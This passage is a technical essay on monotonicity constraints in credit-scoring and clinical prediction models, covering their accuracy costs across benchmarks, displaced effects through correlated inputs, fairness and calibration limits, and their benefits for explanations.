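There is also a limit to how much a constraint can reduce accuracy. A model that ignores an input satisfies any monotonicity constraint on it. Kriuk (2026) points out in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that the best constrained model can therefore never be less accurate than the best model trained without the constrained inputs. This holds for any measure of accuracy, even if every constraint has the wrong direction.

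A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean that the ordering is right, or that other inputs carry the same information, so the model loses little by ignoring the constrained ones. Kriuk demonstrated the second case with 26,681 records of fires in three classes, from controlled burns to wildfires, using constraints on temperature, humidity, wind and rain. The study measured accuracy by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight. Because location largely stood in for the weather, the constraints lowered macro-F1 by only 0.047 when the model also had each fire's coordinates, compared with 0.347 when it didn't.

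Credit data contain similar substitutes. A bureau's credit score already reflects missed payments, so if a lender leaves the score unconstrained, a monotonicity constraint on missed payments may barely reduce accuracy, whichever direction it imposes.

### Five credit datasets

Koklev's benchmark, the broadest test in lending, compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets. On each dataset, both versions used the same inputs, training cases and test cases. Koklev tuned each version separately, choosing from the same settings (625 combinations for most datasets), and repeated the comparison in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

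The table shows the average loss across the three libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. A higher score is worse.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
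| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Among the 15 pairs of dataset and library, the change in AUC ranged from a gain of 0.5% to a loss of 2.9%. The gain came from CatBoost on the German data and could easily be chance, since the test set had only 300 cases. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero.

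These percentages are relative to the unconstrained model's AUC, which makes the losses look smaller than they are. A 2.4% loss would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.50, so the model would lose about 6% of its advantage over guessing.

The Polish result stands out on every measure. Koklev also found that PR-AUC, which focuses on how well a model picks out the rare bad cases, fell by 13.6–16.4%. Koklev treats the rise in the Brier score as a loss of calibration, but the score also rises when a model gets worse at separating good cases from bad ones, and the fall in PR-AUC suggests that this explains part of the rise.

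Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of this size. That can't be the whole explanation, because a true ordering helps most when data are scarce. It seems more likely that some of the orderings are false when all the other inputs stay fixed. For example, the constraints require that predicted risk never rise with either net profit or profit before interest and tax, each measured relative to assets. Each rule is sensible alone, but if net profit stays the same while profit before interest and tax rises, the company must be paying more interest or tax. A larger interest bill could well be a warning sign, but the constrained model can't raise its risk estimate in response.

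### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev also reversed every constraint and retrained the XGBoost models, so that a higher income, for instance, could never lower the predicted risk. On average, this reduced AUC by 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the intended directions.

| Dataset | Fall in AUC, intended directions | Fall in AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
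| Polish companies | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Koklev takes the large losses from reversed constraints as support for the chosen directions. Combined with Kriuk's ceiling, they also help rule out the other explanation for a small loss, that the model had little need for the constrained inputs. Reversing the constraints on *Give Me Some Credit* caused a 21.2% loss, so leaving out those inputs should cause a loss of at least about that much. Constraining them in the intended direction caused a loss of only 0.2%. The same reasoning applies to Lending Club. On these two datasets, the small loss is good evidence that the orderings fit the data.

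The evidence is much weaker for the Polish data, where imposing the intended directions reduced accuracy by more than half as much as imposing the reversed ones. A list of 41 directions can also contain several mistakes and still do better than the same list with every direction reversed, so the test supports the list as a whole but not each direction on it.

### What the benchmark can't show

Koklev chose the directions from the training data, which favours orderings that reduce accuracy little, because the training and test cases usually come from the same population. A lender that requires an ordering for ethical reasons, or to avoid bad incentives, can't drop it when the data disagree, so it may lose more accuracy than the benchmark suggests.

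Some of the directions also look more like patterns in the data than reasoned assumptions. In the Taiwanese data, Koklev constrained marital status, coded as a number, because single customers and "others" default more often on average than married ones. A US lender could not use that input to score applicants. Koklev also required risk never to fall as the credit limit rises, reasoning that a higher limit means more exposure. But banks tend to give higher limits to customers they trust, so this constraint may be wrong and may explain part of the 1.1% loss.

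Each dataset had only one split into training and test cases. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test cases 1,000 times, so they don't include the variation from training on different borrowers. This matters most for the German data, where training on a different set of 700 cases might have changed the result.

In the Lending Club test, Koklev trained the models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on later loans, from 2017 and 2018. The other four tests used random splits, which show how a model performs on more people like those it was trained on.

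### Winners and losers at Lending Club

An average loss in accuracy does not show which borrowers' scores change. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues examined this in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, using XGBoost models trained on Lending Club data. They found that the constraints pulled predicted default probabilities towards the mean, lowering the highest and raising the lowest. Theaverage predictions fell by more for borrowers who went on to default than for those who repaid. The team says this would explain why the constrained model did worse.

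That explanation is incomplete, because moving every PD the same fraction of the way to the mean would produce the same pattern without worsening the ranking. Suppose defaulters have an average predicted PD of 28%, other borrowers 18% and everyone together 20%. If every PD moves a tenth of the way to 20%, the defaulters' average falls by 0.8 points and the others' rises by 0.2. Every borrower keeps the same rank, so the AUC doesn't change. For AUC to fall, the constraint must move some borrowers past others in the ranking.

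Two members of the team, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso (2025), in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, write that the borrowers whose low PDs rose were often younger people with higher incomes. This may seem odd if the model must never treat a higher income as riskier, but the constraint limits only how the PD changes with income, not its level. Suppose an unconstrained model gives otherwise identical applicants these PDs:

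| Income | Unconstrained PD | PD after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 14% | 14% |
| $90,000 | 8% | 10% |
| $120,000 | 12% | 10% |

The applicant earning $90,000 now looks riskier. This is unfair if the 8% was accurate, because people earning $90,000 really were safer and the constraint overstates their risk. If the 8% reflected a chance pattern in the training data, the applicant has only lost an advantage that the data didn't justify. Comparing the affected borrowers' default rates with the predictions made with and without the constraint would help show which explanation is right.

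The team concludes that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but the effect depends on the lender's cutoff. If the average PD is 20% and the lender refuses anyone above 10%, pulling estimates towards the mean pushes some safe applicants over the cutoff. If it refuses only those above 30%, some risky applicants drop below the cutoff and get loans. A lender that switches to a constrained model should therefore reset its cutoff.

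de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe the loss of accuracy as "in the second decimal", without naming the measure. If they mean AUC, the loss is around 0.01, roughly ten times what Koklev found on loans from the same platform. The two studies used different inputs. Koklev's models had eight, while the other team's included the loan's term and the size of its instalments, and may have had more constraints. So the cost can vary considerably even within one lender's data.

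### Whether small losses matter

De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso argue that even a small loss of accuracy is a concern in lending, because misclassifying a small percentage of loans can be expensive. To get a sense of scale, suppose 6.7% of applicants would default, the lender approves the 80% with the best scores, and its unconstrained model has an AUC of 0.80. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and of other applicants follow bell curves of equal width.

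| Relative loss of AUC | Defaults per 100,000 approved loans | Extra defaults | Extra losses at $6,000 per default |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3,386 | – | – |
| 0.2% | 3,409 | about 24 | about $0.14 million |
| 2.4% | 3,664 | about 280 | about $1.7 million |

If the average loan is $10,000, the 100,000 loans total $1 billion. The smaller loss is then about 0.014% of the money lent, which the lender could easily accept in exchange for scores it can explain. The larger loss is about 0.17%, which could matter to a lender with thin margins. The claim is therefore reasonable for losses like those in the Polish data, but much weaker for losses like those in the two largest datasets.

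Statistical tests don't show whether a loss is large enough to matter. XGBoost's loss of 0.1% on the Lending Club test set was clearly distinguishable from zero because the set had 225,277 loans, but it was still tiny.

AUC can also understate the loss of accuracy, because it averages over the whole ranking while many decisions depend on one end of it. Dryha, Levchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for delinquency risk monitoring in U.S. auto lease securitizations*, tested models that predict which car leases will be at least 30 days behind in the next month. Of 198,301 monthly records, 768 were followed by such a delinquency. When each model flagged the riskiest 1%, or 1,984 records, an unconstrained boosted-tree model caught 104 of these delinquencies and a restricted one caught 61. The restrictions limited complexity, for example by using shallower trees, and were not monotonicity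 constraints, so these numbers don't measure how much accuracy is lost to monotonicity. They do show why a lender that reviews only its riskiest accounts should compare models on those accounts.

### New hospitals, later years and unfamiliar inputs

Supporters of constraints argue instead that a constrained model should do better on new data because it can't learn chance reversals. Theory supports this when the ordering is true and data are scarce. A constraint might also help when conditions change, if a reversal reflects something temporary, such as a policy of collecting certain debts more aggressively.

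Koklev's Lending Club test gives this argument little support. On loans made two or three years after the training data ended, the constrained models did about as well as the unconstrained ones or very slightly worse. LightGBM's AUC rose by 0.02%, a change indistinguishable from zero. But the test years contained no recession, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would compare in a crisis.

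*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in medicine. The study predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. An unconstrained XGBoost model often learned that more advanced disease meant a lower risk. Moving a patient to the next worse tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of tests. The data already had this pattern, with cancer returning in 45.1% of patients at the earliest stage and 28.4% at the next, probably because sicker patients got more aggressive treatment.

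Constraining 7 of the 18 inputs removed the violations. The average AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Abbas and colleagues tested the models on groups of hospitals left out of training, the constrained and unconstrained versions both had an AUC of 0.721.

This is an example of Kriuk's ceiling. The constrained model almost stopped using stage, which ranked 17th of the 18 inputs in importance, rather than learning that a worse stage raises the risk. The other inputs made up for the loss. Abbas and colleagues argue that this model is safer for hospitals that assign treatment differently. That is plausible, but testing on held-out hospitals from the same trial doesn't show it, because they probably followed similar treatment policies.

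Tests on unfamiliar cases can also make a constraint look cheap for the wrong reason. Kriuk repeated the wildfire comparison while leaving out larger and larger regions for testing:

| Size of the regions left out | Value of the weather inputs (macro-F1) | Cost of constraining them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| 10 degrees | 0.005 | −0.014 |

With the largest regions, the constrained model did slightly better. But at that size the weather inputs contributed almost nothing to the model, so constraining them could hardly reduce its accuracy. The gain was also smaller than 0.022, the largest error Kriuk found in comparisons where which model should do better follows from theory.

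The most favourable result comes from advertising. *R&F-Inventory* (2026) tested models that predict how many people a campaign will reach, using campaigns with higher price limits and longer schedules than those in the training data. Models designed to be monotone had lower errors than ordinary boosted trees, but the two differed in model type as well as in the constraint. Boosted trees give the same prediction for every value beyond the last split, so they do badly outside the range of their training data with or without a constraint.

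Tan found evidence of this in artificial records of how borrowers' exposure, such as the share of a credit limit in use, changed over time. When inputs went beyond the training range, constrained boosted trees with only a few summary inputs gave many borrowers the same score, but a monotone network whose score always rose with its inputs could still rank them. Both models satisfied the monotonicity constraint, so the difference came from how they extrapolated.

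Tan also argues that comparing constrained with unconstrained models is the wrong test when the ordering is mandatory. Lenders can already feed monotone summaries of past exposure, such as its recent average or maximum, into constrained boosted trees, so a new monotone model should have to outperform that combination. Tan's argument makes sense for lenders that have decided to require the ordering, but those still deciding need to know how much accuracy they would lose by requiring it.

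A lender could measure the constraint's effect on accuracy in a recession by training three models on loans from good years: one unconstrained, one constrained and one without the constrained inputs. It would then test all three on loans from a recession, using the cutoff it would apply in practice. If the first two models performed about equally well, comparing them with the third would show whether the constrained ordering is right or the inputs hardly matter.

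## What a monotone model can still get wrong

A constraint on one input does not restrict how the model uses the others. If the training data contain a reversed effect, the model can still learn it through an unconstrained input, and accuracy then hardly changes.

### The same pattern through another input

Suppose a bank phones every borrower who makes a seriously late payment, and most of them catch up. In its records, 5% of these borrowers later default, compared with 8% of everyone else. The bank trains a model on two yes-or-no inputs: whether the borrower has made a seriously late payment, and whether the borrower has paid more than $100 in late fees. It requires that a seriously late payment never lower the PD but sets no direction for fees. In these invented data, fees have no effect of their own, but they usually accompany a seriously late payment:

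| Seriously late payment | Fees over $100 | Borrowers | Unconstrained PD | Constrained PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 8,800 | 8% | 7.97% |
| no | yes | 200 | 8% | 5.55% |
| yes | no | 100 | 5% | 7.97% |
| yes | yes | 900 | 5% | 5.55% |

The constrained model has no monotonicity violations. Among borrowers with the same fees, a seriously late payment makes no difference to the probability of default (PD), so a plot of its effect is flat. But high fees now lower the PD by 2.4 points, and borrowers with a seriously late payment still have a lower average PD than the rest (5.8% against 7.9%). The constraint changes the PD by less than 0.6 points for 97% of borrowers.

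In the discussion that Garve started, one of InterpretML's developers warned that this can happen with any learning method. A user replied that checking for correlated inputs is already standard practice. That helps, but a model with 64 inputs has 2,016 pairs to check, and several inputs together can stand in for a constrained one even if none of them is strongly correlated with it. A more thorough check is to train a second model to predict the constrained input from the unconstrained ones. If it predicts well, the unconstrained inputs can reintroduce the forbidden effect.

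The bank can check whether the effect has come back by training an unconstrained model on the same data and comparing the two. Here the clearest sign is that fees have no effect in the unconstrained model but a strongly negative one in the constrained model. The gap in average PD between borrowers with and without a seriously late payment shrinks only from 3.0 points in the unconstrained model to 2.1 in the constrained one, so most of the reversal remains.

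A list of the most important inputs is less useful for this purpose because it doesn't show the direction of an effect. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso found that much the same inputs, including loan term and income, mattered most at Lending Club with and without constraints. In the bladder cancer study by Abbas and colleagues, the ten most important inputs looked plausible in both versions of the model. Neither list included carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease, although adding it lowered the unconstrained model's predicted risk in 90.2% of tests.

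To guard against displaced effects, Abbas and colleagues left out composite scores that partly repeat a patient's tumour stage or carcinoma in situ status. The model could have used these scores to reproduce the reversed effects despite the constraints. Its accuracy stayed the same because its 11 unconstrained inputs made up for the lost information, but equal accuracy can't show whether those inputs also brought back some of the reversal. A better test is whether patients at a worse stage still get a lower predicted risk on average.

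The bank could also apply the monotonicity constraint to fees. The model would then give every borrower a PD of 7.7%, which removes the reversal but also any distinction between borrowers. To learn how risky late payers are when they don't get a phone call, the bank needs data on late payers it didn't phone.

### Warnings that disappear

A strange curve can be the first sign of bad data. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), Chen, Tan and colleagues fitted an additive model to the pneumonia records in which a heart rate of 0 means that the rate was normal or missing. The model added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for heart rates from 38 to 125, most of which are normal, but subtracted 0.04 for a rate of 0. This odd result led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, which previous users of the data hadn't noticed.

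If a hospital later gave the model real readings, it would overestimate the odds of death by about 30% for patients with normal heart rates. Chen and colleagues corrected this by lowering that part of the curve to about the level for a rate of 0.

A constraint could have hidden the clue. If the team had required risk to fall as the heart rate rises towards the normal range, the many patients whose heart rate was coded as 0 would have kept the risk curve almost flat up to that range, so the curve would have looked unremarkable.

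Sometimes the data are correct, and a violation of monotonicity reflects how people produced them. Koklev shows that a constraint removes dips from the repayment curve in the Taiwanese credit-card data, and calls the dips spurious. They may be, but debt collection could also explain them, and a team that saw only the constrained curve would have no reason to investigate. A constraint on asthma in the pneumonia data would likewise hide the reversal that revealed the effect of treatment.

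A team can inspect an unconstrained model first and constrain it afterwards. Abbas and colleagues estimate that their test of directions takes an afternoon, but someone has to repeat the inspection whenever the bank or hospital retrains the model, because new data can bring new faults.

A reviewer should plot the effect of each input across the whole dataset, because looking at a few individual cases isn't enough. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to detect a missing-values fault from the explanations of a model's predictions. The algorithm could detect the fault, but it was less accurate when it saw ten or fewer cases at a time.

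A strange curve may just be noise, though. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model on the same data to predict survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Both models broke the expected ordering on cancer stage, but their curves looked very different. A dip that appears in only one type of model, or changes with the random seed, is probably noise, but one that persists across model types and seeds needs an explanation before anyone removes it.

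### Unequal errors and poor calibration

Even if every ordering is right and no effect has moved to another input, a model can treat groups unequally. In this invented example, a lender scores two groups of 1,000 applicants on missed payments alone and refuses anyone with two or more:

| Missed payments | PD | Decision | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | approve | 700 | 400 |
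| One | 10% | approve | 200 | 300 |
| Two or more | 20% | refuse | 100 | 300 |

Suppose the PDs are accurate for both groups. In group A, 925 applicants would repay, and the lender refuses 80 of them, or 8.6%. In group B, 890 would repay, and it refuses 240, or 27%. An applicant who would repay is therefore about three times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A, although the score is perfectly ordered and doesn't use group membership.

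ProPublica made a similar complaint about COMPAS in 2016, reporting that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had been rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. When groups have different rates of reoffending or default, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards, and requiring monotonicity doesn't help to choose between them.

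The score could also be wrong for one group. Suppose group B applicants with two or more missed payments default only 12% of the time, perhaps because many of them have irregular paydays. The model's 20% estimate is then far too high for them, but their true risk still rises with missed payments, so a monotonicity test would not detect the error. Comparing predicted and actual default rates within each group would reveal it.

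Calibration and monotonicity are generally separate properties. Halving every PD would ruin the calibration but preserve the order. Conversely, when Abbas and colleagues recalibrated their unconstrained model, one standard measure of calibration reached its ideal value of 1.00, but the reversed effects remained.

Wang and Gupta prove that a model can give two groups the same average score and still violate monotonicity by arbitrarily large amounts. They also prove that if a model should favour the poorer of two groups, replacing it with the closest monotone model never increases the richer group's advantage in average score. With more than two groups, the replacement can widen the gap between a particular pair.

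Among the classroom projects in their data that went on to succeed, Wang and Gupta also measured the largest gap in selection rates favouring richer schools. With two inputs, monotonicity constraints cut this gap from 0.71 to 0.04 percentage points. With 28 inputs, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.33 points. They think the benefit shrank because the extra inputs gave the model more ways to tell richer and poorer schools apart.

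### Proxies and the wrong target

Inputs can also stand in for race. Suppose a lender uses the average income of an applicant's neighbourhood and requires that a higher average never raise the predicted probability of default. Applicants from richer neighbourhoods may in fact default less often, but where neighbourhoods are segregated, using this input gives many Black applicants worse scores than white applicants elsewhere with the same personal finances. Wang and Gupta warn that monotonicity constraints don't remove this kind of indirect discrimination.

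A model can also predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool used each patient's predicted health costs as a stand-in for how much care they would need. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. At the score where the tool automatically selected patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

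The model did not use race as an input, and a monotonicity constraint would not have removed the disparity. Even if another chronic condition never lowered the predicted cost, the model would still predict cost instead of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Removing it requires a different prediction target, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

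### Order lost after the model

A monotone model's scores can still lead to decisions in the wrong order. Suppose the bank's new constrained model gives Ruth, with one missed payment, a score of 645 and Colin, with two, a score of 635. The bank normally requires 650, but it accepts 630 from members of Colin's group to reduce the difference in error rates between groups, so it lends to Colin and not to Ruth, who has missed fewer payments.

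Strictly, this isn't a violation, because Ruth and Colin now differ in group as well as in missed payments. It would be a violation if the cutoff depended on an ordered input. For example, the bank might accept 630 under a second-chance scheme for people with two or more missed payments. Ruth could then get the loan by missing another payment.

Policy rules can have the same effect. A rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy is safe to combine with a monotone score, because both favour the better applicant. But a fraud rule that blocks unusually high stated incomes can turn an approval into a refusal when income rises. The bank may have a good reason for such a rule, and if so, it should record the rule as a deliberate exception.

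Suppose the bank refuses Ruth in March and then retrains its model, and she applies again in April after paying off some debt. Her score can fall even if nothing else in her file has changed and both versions of the model are monotone, because each version's guarantee covers only scores from that version. For a limited period, the bank could score returning applicants with both versions and use the better result.

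Randomness during scoring can cause a similar fault. To estimate uncertainty, some systems switch off random parts of a network, repeat the prediction and average the results. Tan's recurrent network is monotone for every random choice of parts. But if the software makes different choices for Ruth and Colin, it is in effect comparing the results of different models. Using the same choices for every applicant avoids this.

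### Explanations that are easier to compute

Monotonicity has benefits that don't depend on accuracy. One is that it becomes easy to find a small set of facts that guarantees a decision. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, give the example of a student with 10 out of 10 on a quiz, 10 on an exam, 5 for homework and no optional project. The final score is the higher of the project mark and

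0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework,

and a score of 9 or more earns an A. Their method tests one input at a time by running the model with that input at its lowest value and again at its highest:

| Input tested | Grade at its lowest value | Grade at its highest value | Part of the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | yes |
| Exam | E | A | yes |
| Homework | A | A | no |
| Project | A | A | no |

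Once the method drops an input, it keeps that input at its lowest value in one run and its highest in the other while it tests the rest. If both runs give the same grade, monotonicity guarantees that grade for every combination of values in between. The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A, whatever the other two marks are. The method runs the model only twice for each input.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that looks for similar rules by sampling. On data about bankruptcy risk, their method ran the model an average of 24 times per explanation, while Anchor ran it 1,217 times per case. For 64.1% of cases, Anchor gave a rule that another case could satisfy and still get a different answer from the model.

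Some other types of model share this advantage. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) lists several for which finding one such explanation is easy, including single decision trees, although *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing these explanations. For boosted trees and random forests, the problem is hard in theory, but existing methods often solve it efficiently in practice.

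The method also requires a direction for every input, which few credit models have. A lender could fix the inputs that lack a direction at the applicant's values and test only the rest. The explanation would then apply only to people who match the applicant on the fixed inputs.

### Contributions that can still mislead

Monotonicity also makes methods that divide a score among its inputs more reliable, though none is perfect. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) trained an unconstrained neural network on the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset. For one borrower, a second payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted probability of default (PD) by 1.5 percentage points, but the Shapley value for such delays rose, so the explanation hid the violation. In a monotone model, another late payment can't lower the PD, and Chen shows that it can't lower the Shapley value either if the reference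 case stays the same.

Shapley values can still misrepresent a pairwise ordering. In one of Chen's examples, the risk score is log(1 + 10a + 9b), where a counts long delays and b counts shorter ones. One more long delay always adds more than one more short delay. These are the contributions for a borrower with four long delays and one short one:

| Method | Four long delays | Average per long delay | One short delay |
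|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The Shapley values make a short delay look almost twice as serious as a long one, so a borrower could conclude that paying later does less harm. This happens because each extra delay has less effect than the one before. Half the time, the Shapley method counts the short delay as the first of the five, when its effect is largest, but it gives each of the four long delays their average effect.

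Integrated Gradients gets this comparison right, but the contribution it assigns to an input can fall when that input gets worse, even though the score correctly shows more risk. A lender that uses both individual and pairwise orderings therefore has to choose which of the two kinds of misleading explanation to avoid.

### Advice that cannot backfire

If a model is monotone, an applicant who improves an ordered input and changes nothing else can't get a lower score. The lender can also run the model once to check whether improving certain inputs, such as missed payments and debt, could ever be enough, by setting them to their best possible values. If the applicant still fails, no smaller improvement in those inputs will work, though one might in an unconstrained model.

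The guarantee covers changes to the model's inputs, which may not correspond to the actions people take. Tan notes that lenders usually constrain calculated summaries, such as an average balance, and not the monthly records behind them. Paying off and closing a card changes several summaries at once, and some may move in an unfavourable direction. Constraining each input separately also doesn't prevent a borrower from gaining by paying later, as Chen and Ye's additive model showed. Before advising a borrower, a lender should therefore simulate the whole action by recalculating every input it affects.

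### Whether reviewers trust these models too much

A reviewer who sees only sensible curves may stop looking for displaced effects, bad data or unequal errors. Vallon and colleagues didn't test this, but in a related experiment they showed clinicians how a constrained and an unconstrained model made predictions for individual prostate cancer patients. The more the two models differed in how they handled a patient, the more clearly the clinicians' assessments distinguished them. They also cite work from the early 2000s in which medical experts preferred rules that followed the expected orderings.

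Experts who prefer constrained models may be right, so their preference doesn't prove that they trust those models too much. But the experiment suggests that reviewers will find it hardest to tell two models apart when their predictions are nearly the same, which happens when a forbidden effect has moved to another input. A more direct test would plant the same fault, such as a miscoded column, in the data for constrained and unconstrained models and count how often reviewers found it in each.
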